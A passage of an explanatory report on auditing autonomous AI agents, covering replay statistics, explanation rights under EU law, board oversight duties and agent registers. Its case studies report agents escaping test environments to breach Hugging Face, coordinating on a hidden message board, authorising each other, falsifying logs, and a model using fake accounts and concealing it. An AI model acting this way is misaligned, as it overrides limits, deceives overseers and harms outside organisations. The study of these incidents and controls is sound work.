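The company must also record the model version, the software and hardware that ran it, and the source of randomness for each choice. Mahale recommends computing each random draw only from the run's identifier, step number and repeat number, so that a change at one step doesn't alter the draws at later ones. This takes no extra work if designed in from the start, but it can't be added later, and customers of a commercial model may have no control over it. Keeping the model's word probabilities at each step would allow finer comparisons,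 but it is the most expensive item on the list.

Every tool needs a label showing whether it is safe to run again, so that a replay can't pay another €48,000. There must also be a fixed rule for what counts as the outcome, such as "money left the account", because using another model to judge the outcome would add that model's own variation to the result. Nobody has yet tried Mahale's full list on a working system.

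### How many repeats?

Since outputs vary, one run with the note and one without would establish almost nothing. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to change a step, let the agent continue several times and look at the spread of outcomes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses five runs with the changed step and five with the original step as a control, and estimates the effect as the difference between the two success rates. For the payment, the effect would be the share of runs that end in payment with the original note minus the share with the changed one.

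Five runs of each kind are enough only for a very large effect. Suppose the agent pays in all five runs with the note and in none without it. If the note made no difference, a split this complete in that direction would occur by chance once in 252 times. If the agent also pays in two of the five runs without the note, the probability rises to one in 12, which is weak evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the payment rate from 90% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need a little over 30 runs of each kind. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400. The auditor should therefore choose the smallest effect that would matter and work out the number of runs before starting.

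Control runs, in which nothing is changed, matter as much as the score. Mahale built a four-step example in which a retrieval step was decisive and two other steps had no effect. When every later step was free to come out differently, one of the irrelevant steps scored −0.50, the same as the decisive one, because rerunning from that point changed the outcome by itself. An auditor who deletes an irrelevant calendar note and sees the payment disappear in half the runs could likewise conclude that the note caused the payment, unless control runs show that the payment disappears just as often with the note in place.

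Reusing the original random draws gives the irrelevant steps a score of zero, but a zero doesn't prove that a step was harmless. In about one run in ten, the decisive step also scored zero because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out.

Repeating the replay more times doesn't correct a faulty reconstruction either. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging can't generally remove a systematic error. If the restored accounts contain the wrong bank details, a thousand runs will only make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer.

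Even a sound replay may not identify a single cause. Mahale compared two reasonable rules for identifying the cause, one based on when the outcome became settled and the other on which step contributed most. The two rules gave different steps in 52 of 60 trials. In the payment case, the first might give the payment call and the second the search that retrieved the note, so auditors have to specify which question their report answers.

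### Legal rights to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. At a minimum, the right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The organisation must also explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person.

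The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

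An agent's full log would therefore be a poor answer to such a request. The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual replay, but an agent, unlike a credit formula, may give different results on the same input. A company would need to run the replay enough times to know that a higher income would have changed the result before it could honestly tell a customer so.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one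 clearly extends to decisions in which a human took part. Mahale observes that the explanation need not cover how the system produced its output, so the deployer could comply without knowing which retrieval or tool call was decisive.

Mahale reads Article 86 as having applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside those sections. Steptoe, another law firm, confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates.

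A deployer might still dispute the date, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. If Mahale is correct, people will have a right to an explanation 16 months before the Act requires anyone to keep the logs that could support one.

Neither right would help the manufacturer's supplier. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and paying invoices isn't a high-risk use under Annex III. The supplier would have to rely on its contract, which presumably still entitles it to €48,000 regardless of why the agent acted. Both rights would be much more likely to apply to an ambient agent that cut people's credit limits overnight as new account data arrived.

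### Are causes enough?

One view is that accountability requires only a causal account. Such an account rests on evidence that others can check, identifies the control that failed, and lets a company assign the loss and prevent a repeat. People's stated reasons are often unreliable too, and the supplier can recover its money without anyone examining the finance manager's motives. On this view, asking a model for its reasons only adds a plausible story to the facts already on file.

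The same causes can also lead to a proper payment. Suppose the supplier really had changed banks and a clerk really had phoned. The email, the note, the permission and the payment could all look the same in the agent's log. The two cases differ in whether anyone had good grounds to believe the new details, and a list of causes inside the system doesn't settle that. IBM illustrates the problem with an agent that reverses a software release at two in the morning. When an auditor later asks who authorised this and why, the team leader only points to the AI.

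Auditors need reasons, but these don't have to come from the model. The person who approved the standing instruction can explain why an agent was allowed to change bank details based on its own notes, and can face consequences if the explanation is poor. For payments under a clear written rule, an account of what caused the action, together with that person's explanation, should be enough.

Explaining why a system acted is harder when an agent uses discretion, as it would in cutting someone's credit limit. The model may weigh factors that nobody wrote down, and the person who approved its instruction may have no view on that customer. The customer can't contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. The company should either limit the agent to rules it can state in advance, or have a person adopt specific reasons before the decision takes effect.

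## What have investigations of real cases found?

The €48,000 payment is an invented example. The best-documented real cases involve a broker's trading software and AI agents under test at two laboratories. None exactly matches an ambient system, because the trading software contained no AI and the agents were working on tasks that researchers had set. But in each case, software took harmful steps that nobody had requested, and investigators had to work out afterwards what it had done and who could have stopped it.

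### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The software that failed, SMARS, took each incoming customer order and sent smaller orders to stock exchanges until it had filled the original. An incoming order triggered it, as an email triggers the manufacturer's agent. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm.

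The fault developed over nine years. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

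When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. This is an extreme example of an old instruction staying in effect after it was no longer needed, since the flag could still start Power Peg after its meaning had changed.

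Knight had evidence of the problem before it lost any money. Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened.

As Knight's losses built, senior staff saw a large position growing in one of the firm's accounts at the market opening. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each one had come from. In trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused orders arriving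 at those servers to start Power Peg too.

According to the SEC, Knight could have averted the event by having a second person check the installation or by having a procedure for monitoring the emails. The first claim is easier to accept, because the emails would have helped only a reader who knew that Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, was not supposed to be running.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that desk's procedures but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. Its written inventory of systems was also incomplete, and at first omitted a group that produced a significant share of the firm's trading. Reviewers had to fix the inventory before they could assess any controls, and an auditor would have to do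 the same with an agent register that lists only some of the agents.

The SEC (2013) published its findings 14 months after the event and called the case its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

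Knight was the only respondent in the SEC's order, although its chief executive had signed the annual certificate for its controls in March 2012. Because of a drafting error, the certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the error was unintentional and that he had believed he was certifying compliance. His signature identified someone who could be asked for an explanation, but the certification hadn't led anyone to examine SMARS.

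### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the agents involved were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, but the attack was not part of any task OpenAI had given them. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established.

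The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left a note on a shared server asking other agents for a missing file | No response reported |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using such notes, and saw instances of forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
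| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity on the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the server, and a second alert followed | Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, closed some weaknesses and resumed testing |
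| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | No response reported |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
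| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and announced its role the next day |

The most revealing entry is for 27 June, when OpenAI's own responders identified the message board. Another team had already seen it in use in May. Yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July, so the information had not reached the people who decided whether testing could resume.

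Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach through a July audit. OpenAI says it did so through an investigation that began with the 19 July alert about an attack on its own systems. OpenAI treats that attack as separate from the events that led to the breach, so it may have discovered its part in the breach only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI.

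OpenAI might also have caught the problem sooner with software it was already using to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The software covered many training runs and most of OpenAI's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has worked on its monitoring since the incident and now knows what to look for.

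According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Reading those credentials isn't the same as tampering with the sensors, but it shows why a company should keep such credentials out of reach of the agents it monitors.

The case applies directly to ambient systems in two ways. First, an agent may have instructions it can't carry out. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A standing instruction can also become impossible. An agent told to pay every invoice on time needs instructions for what to do when a supplier closes its account. Otherwise, it may find some other way to complete the payment.

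Agents also accepted permission from one another. In an exchange that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. A second agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first then wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and continued. An auditor who searched that run for an authorisation would find one, although no person had given it. The manufacturer's phone note had the same defect.

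The problem also spread from one run to another through the agents' own data. During the weeks when the first message board existed, OpenAI trained the agents that later built the second, so clearing the server did not remove the behaviour. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

### Reconstructing what the agents did

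Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it. According to Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't identify the model responsible. Commercial AI tools were of little help because they refused to process the attack code. Jacobs (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers.

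The two companies identified the source by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders found on 20 July. Its evidence also included the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI made the connection about a day after the alert, but nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board in use. It published its full technical report on 26 August.

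Establishing what the agents had done and why took much more work. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The three had planned to spend two days there, and they substantially revised their findings on each return visit as OpenAI supplied more data.

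The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. From these they worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, although every instance the investigators found was a small test.

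To find out how much activity was missing from the transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. An auditor would compare a bank statement with an agent's log in the same way. The investigators concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset.

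Nobody could read all the material in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they also made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher would have avoided most of the errors but couldn't have covered the material in time. Auditors of large ambient systems will probably also have to accept more errors in order to cover the material.

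The investigators also had no access to the main model, so they couldn't replay a run with one input changed. OpenAI later ran a related test and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. The harness is therefore an important part of the explanation, but the test doesn't show which message or note led a particular agent to join in.

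The investigation was partly independent. METR and Redwood took no payment, and the investigators write that they indicate any redactions by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. But OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the quality of its own response from the investigation. The public explanation of why the warnings in May and June led to nothing therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing the matter.

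The UN panel's brief doesn't fill that gap, because it relies on the two companies' disclosures, the METR investigation and wider research. But it goes further in naming what failed. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes it as listing "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". Only the first two are meant to contain agents, while the others depend on people reading evidence and acting on it.

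### Who answered for the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs should have prompted a faster response, restricted access to the model and delayed some training. It also changed its rules for severe alerts from its reasoning monitor, so responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the advice given on 27 June, responders let the run continue even after confirming that the activity was real. OpenAI's report identifies the people who gave that advice only by their role.

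Consequences have come more slowly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, didn't sue. Jacobs reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power for work on defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote. It later showed more than a thousand full transcripts to outside investigators, but not to researchers in general.

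Weil, a law professor, explains why a lawsuit against OpenAI would be difficult. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable, however carefully it had hired and trained that employee. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. That would be difficult because OpenAI holds the relevant evidence and there is no settled standard of reasonable care for testing such a model.

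Weil wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed the warnings of May and June. Those warnings would probably strengthen a claim of negligence, because relaxing a model's safeguards for a test is harder to defend if the company continues after responders have found agents using a server as a message board and a route through the network.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that he accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate controls, misleading the public and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), the complaint also alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times,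 but made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Jacobs reports that some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment, while Delangue calls the event the first autonomous agent cyberattack. OpenAI attributes the escape to previously unknown weaknesses in the software. The disagreement matters for accountability because someone is usually responsible for a configuration mistake. Both sides could be partly right, but neither explains why the June run was allowed to continue.

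### Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search roughly 141,000 existing transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

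Random samples are good for estimating how often common errors occur, but a search like this for rare and serious ones has to cover every record. If each of the four incidents appeared in only one transcript, a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of them, and one who read 10,000 about a 25% chance. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have needed to read around 74,000, more than half of the collection.

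A full search can also miss cases. The first count was three, so even a company that searches everything can need to check again. No one can search for a kind of behaviour they haven't thought of, and Anthropic knew what to look for because OpenAI had just described it.

Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* describes more disclosures in August. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had used fake accounts mimicking real people to gain access to a service, then tried to conceal what it had done. The next day, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test by an outside firm.

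Most of these accounts come from the companies involved, which have reasons to overstate or understate what happened. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that companies like OpenAI have always had an interest in hyping what their systems can do. California's complaint, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The institute's finding is more credible because the institute doesn't sell the model it tested.

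### Clinical notes and everyday agents

Laboratories keep full transcripts of their tests. In a doctor's surgery, the comparable evidence is the recording that an ambient note-taker uses to draft the patient's note. Suppose a patient mentions that penicillin once gave her a rash, but the draft leaves this out and the doctor signs it. An auditor with the recording could find the omission in minutes, but without it would have to rely on what the doctor and patient remember. The signature makes the doctor responsible for the note, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the draft against the conversation.

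Omissions are therefore harder to audit than inventions. A doctor may notice a false statement in a draft, but nothing on the page shows what was left out. A study that compares drafts only with signed notes will also miss any omission that the doctor missed.

An error rate for such a tool means little unless the reader knows what was counted. If a tool has a 2% chance of omitting each relevant fact, independently, and a typical consultation contains 30 such facts, about 45% of its notes will omit at least one. A supplier could accurately advertise the 2% rate even though a patient would care more about the 45%, and most about which facts were missing.

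There can be even less evidence about personal agents. Anadolu mentions an Australian man whose agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a full Pilates class, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. He had asked for a place, so this agent did have a user prompt. The other customer presumably saw an ordinary cancellation, with no sign that an agent had caused it, so she would have had no reason to ask for an investigation.

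### Missing or unread?

In the documented cases, the evidence that could have prevented or limited the harm mostly existed, but people didn't use it well. People at Knight received the emails, but nobody was responsible for reading them. OpenAI's responders investigated their alert and correctly identified what the agents were doing, but judged that the agents didn't need to be stopped. Better logs would not have changed either outcome. Knight needed someone to read the messages, and OpenAI's responders needed to get their findings to the people who could connect them with what another team had seen in May.

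Staff at both companies also found how an early failure had happened and repaired that fault, but had not yet asked what else the same cause could produce. Knight changed the procedures of the desk that had used test data. OpenAI closed weaknesses in the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

Missing evidence caused more problems after the event. The outside investigators in the OpenAI case lacked times for individual actions, complete transcripts and the model itself, so they could establish the broad course of the attack but were less confident about the details. Hugging Face had records of thousands of events but couldn't identify the attacker until OpenAI compared records with it. An organisation harmed by somebody else's ambient system would be in a similar position, because the system's owner would hold the standing instruction and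 the agent's memory.

These cases probably make missing evidence look rarer than it is. An incident becomes public when someone finds enough evidence to describe it, so failures that left no usable record are unlikely to be listed. If California's figures are right, even OpenAI had published only about a third of the incidents it knew of. An ordinary business is also unlikely to keep records as detailed as a laboratory's transcripts.

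The manufacturer could have both problems. Its log lacks an approval field, and reading the log more carefully won't fix that. It could easily have its accounting system email a daily list of changed bank details, but that would repeat Knight's mistake unless a specific clerk had to check the list before any payment went out.

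## What must a board know and decide?

The board should decide whether an AI agent can pay suppliers overnight, and how much the company is prepared to lose if it goes wrong. A finance manager can handle routine controls, such as having a clerk check a daily list of changed bank details. Directors answer to shareholders for the company's main risks, and they can overrule the executive who wants the agent. There is little law on how directors should make these decisions.

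### Delaware's duty of oversight

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set much of the law on directors. The duty of oversight comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company, and Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* ten years later. Matera, summarising the cases in a March 2026 post on a Columbia Law School blog, writes that directors can be liable if they fail to set up any system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings.

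Either way, shareholders suing on the company's behalf have to show bad faith. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that the judge who decided *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. A 2019 ruling made it easier for such claims to survive an early motion to dismiss. It concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). The case was the first of its kind to reach trial, and the trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would still probably win, although their testimony had raised doubts about whether the company had a proper reporting system.

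In August 2026, a Delaware court dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over the door plug that blew out of one of the company's planes in January 2024. Workers had removed the bolts during a repair without recording it and had not put them back, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. But the directors had received detailed reports on safety and manufacturing, along with management's responses. The shareholders argued that so many reports amounted to a warning, but the court agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing ...". The quotation appears in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, an account by Boeing's lawyers, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley.

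The duty therefore concerns the directors' effort and honesty, and a board can meet this duty even if the company's controls are badly broken. One stolen payment of €48,000 would be far from enough to show a breach. A claim would be more plausible if the company depended on agents for its main business and the board had either never asked for a report on them or read repeated warnings about false payments and done nothing.

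No Delaware court seems to have applied the duty of oversight to AI yet. In June 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis were still predicting how judges would apply it, in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Law firm guidance is similarly tentative. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* says that consciously disregarding known AI risks "could" count as a lack of good faith, especially where AI is critical to the business. Some warnings to directors go further than the cases do. Sneider (2026), in *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*, cites claims against the boards of Boeing and Blue Bell as successful, but an earlier Boeing case had settled and the Blue Bell case had not reached judgment when he wrote.

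Still, the duty has been expanding to cover new subjects and people. In 2023, the court declined to dismiss an oversight claim against a McDonald's officer who was not a director, so the executive in charge of a company's AI agents might also be a defendant. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a ruling that ignoring clear signs of sexual misconduct at work can support an oversight claim.

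Directors may not knowingly break a clear legal rule, but they have more protection where the law is unsettled, as much AI law is. In October 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of Illumina, a biotechnology company that had completed a merger while European and US regulators were challenging it. The directors had taken extensive legal advice, and the court treated their choice as a business judgment under uncertainty, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026).

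### Provision 29 in the UK

Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council publishes for listed companies, deals more directly with whether controls work. It applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026. The board should monitor the company's risk management and internal controls, and review their effectiveness at least once a year. In the annual report, the board should describe how it did this and declare whether the material controls were effective on the balance sheet date. It should also describe any that were not, and what the company is doing about them.

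A company may depart from the provision if it explains why, and no outside auditor has to confirm the declaration. Companies whose financial year is the calendar year will make their first declarations in reports published in 2027, so nobody yet knows how many will mention agents. The Council's guidance gives AI as an example of a new technology over which controls could be material, but each board decides which of its own controls qualify.

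At the manufacturer, a single payment of €48,000 probably wouldn't be material. The control that failed might be, because the check on changed bank details protects every payment to every supplier. If the board classed it as material, the directors would have to find out whether it worked. A certificate like Knight Capital's, which said only that the firm had "processes", would not meet Provision 29. The date is a weakness, however. A control that failed in March and worked again by 31 December could still count as effective. (Separate rules can make senior managers of UK financial firms personally liable.)

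### What surveys say about boards

Before a board can decide anything about agents, some of its members must be responsible for overseeing them. In PwC's *Oversight in the AI era* (2025), 57% of directors said the full board had primary oversight of emerging technology such as AI, while 17% said the audit committee did. Corporate Board Member's *When The Audit Trail Is Only An Algorithm* (2026) says the audit committee has this job in most organisations, but gives no figure. PwC's figures are better evidence, although they come from 2024, before most companies had agents that could act on their own.

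PwC recommends that the audit committee ask whether the company has updated its financial controls for agents that carry out reviews and approvals people used to do. That question would cover the manufacturer's agent even if the full board oversaw AI in general.

Most other figures come from firms that sell related products or advice. The survey that found unapproved agents in 82% of organisations was done for a vendor of control tools. Corporate Board Member cites a survey by EY, which advises companies on AI, in which 99% of organisations reported financial losses related to AI and 64% put them above $1 million. The 99% figure suggests a very broad definition of loss. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* reports a 2025 survey of 300 senior executives by PwC, which also sells AI advice. It found that 79% of their companies were adopting agents, but only 17% had done so across almost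 all workflows. These surveys support the modest conclusion that many boards oversee agents they could not list.

### Setting the limits

EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a ‘heartbeat’* (2026) is one of the few pieces of board guidance written for ambient systems in particular. The "heartbeat" is a timer that wakes an agent to look for work. EY recommends that boards give management 90 days to show five controls, with a named executive:

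- permission levels that separate read-only agents from those that can take high-risk actions
- the minimum access each agent needs, for a limited time where possible
- caps on how fast an agent can make changes and how many it can make at once
- testing that treats all outside content as unsafe
- a kill switch, a way to undo changes, and a rehearsed plan for incidents

EY offers no evidence that companies with these controls lose less money, but each would have helped at the manufacturer. The first control requires deciding which actions an agent may take without a request. ITPro warns against giving an agent a single setting such as "autonomous" or "human approved", because one workflow contains very different decisions. An invoice agent could settle a small discrepancy alone and send an unusual case to a person. A change to a supplier's bank details might need a check outside the agent's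 control, because a clerk who approves the change after reading the agent's note would be relying on the same false claim as the agent.

The board also needs to know how much the company could lose before someone checks the agent's payments, which is roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before the check. Under the manufacturer's rules, the agent can make single payments of up to €10,000 without approval and pay no more than €100,000 a day. If nobody looks at the payments between Friday evening and Monday morning, it could send thieves €200,000 in 20 payments on Saturday and Sunday without breaching either limit. Directors who find that too much can lower the weekend limit or pay someone to check on Saturdays.

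The board of a large company can't set limits for hundreds of agents one by one. It can approve a few permission levels and the largest loss it will accept at each, then let managers assign each agent to a level. But an agent's owner shouldn't be able to raise its limits without someone else's approval, since the owner usually benefits when the agent does more work.

### An entry in the agent register

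An agent register records the results of these decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. They compare this to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited control in writing and can be revoked.

The manufacturer's entry might look like this, with an invented owner:

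| Field | The payments agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Ines Koch, head of accounts payable |
| Purpose | Pay suppliers what we owe them, on time, into accounts that a clerk has checked |
| Permissions | Read the supplier mailbox, invoices and supplier records. Pay up to €10,000 per invoice and €100,000 a day, into accounts unchanged for at least 24 hours. Submit larger payments for approval. No right to edit bank details, open payroll data or change its own permissions |
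| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, after which it stops unless Koch renews it |

Writing down the agent's purpose exposes a fault in the original standing instruction, "keep supplier records current", which arguably allowed the agent to change bank details. Paying invoices doesn't require that power, so the agent loses it.

The expiry date is useful because someone has to reread the entry, but only if renewal takes some thought. If a company renews 200 agents with one click, the dates don't help. It would also make sense for the entry to lapse early if Koch changes jobs. The company would also need to warn her before the date, or its suppliers might be the first to notice that the agent had stopped.

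The accounting system has to block any change of bank details that comes from the agent's account, regardless of what is written in the register, because a register can't stop a payment. The register may also be incomplete, as Knight's inventory of systems was, so internal audit has to check it against what is actually running.

### A name, a date, a number and a tried stop

Directors mostly learn about agents from managers, who may answer a hard question by describing a process. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an answer must include an identifiable person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number someone else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has tried the stop, the manager must say so.

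Suppose a director asks whether the company can stop the payments agent. The answer "Finance has robust procedures for suspending automated systems" fails on all four points. A better answer would be that either Koch or the night IT manager, also identified by name, can stop it, and that this arrangement took effect on 2 November. The answer would also include a test on 20 November, watched by internal audit, in which the last payment left four minutes after the call. The director could then question whether four minutes is too long.

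OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an identifier, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job has been stopped and, if so, refuses the request. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software reuses recent answers from Control Room to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

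Other companies can learn from this design because the stop doesn't depend on the job's own code responding to it. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the system, how many of those stops followed false alerts, or any independent test results. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the 35-second figure is good, but the evidence that the stop has been tested is incomplete.

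The 35 seconds also start only when Control Room receives the order. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that a training run at OpenAI did not stop automatically as expected in September, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A board should therefore ask how much time passed between the first warning and the last harmful action, and how much of it people spent deciding.

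A payments agent may cause harm well after its model stops, because the bank will still carry out payments it has already accepted and another program may process those in a queue. Stopping the agent properly means halting the model, withdrawing its access to the accounts and cancelling any payments still waiting. Even halting the model is difficult with some products. Staufer and colleagues found two with no documented way to stop an agent.

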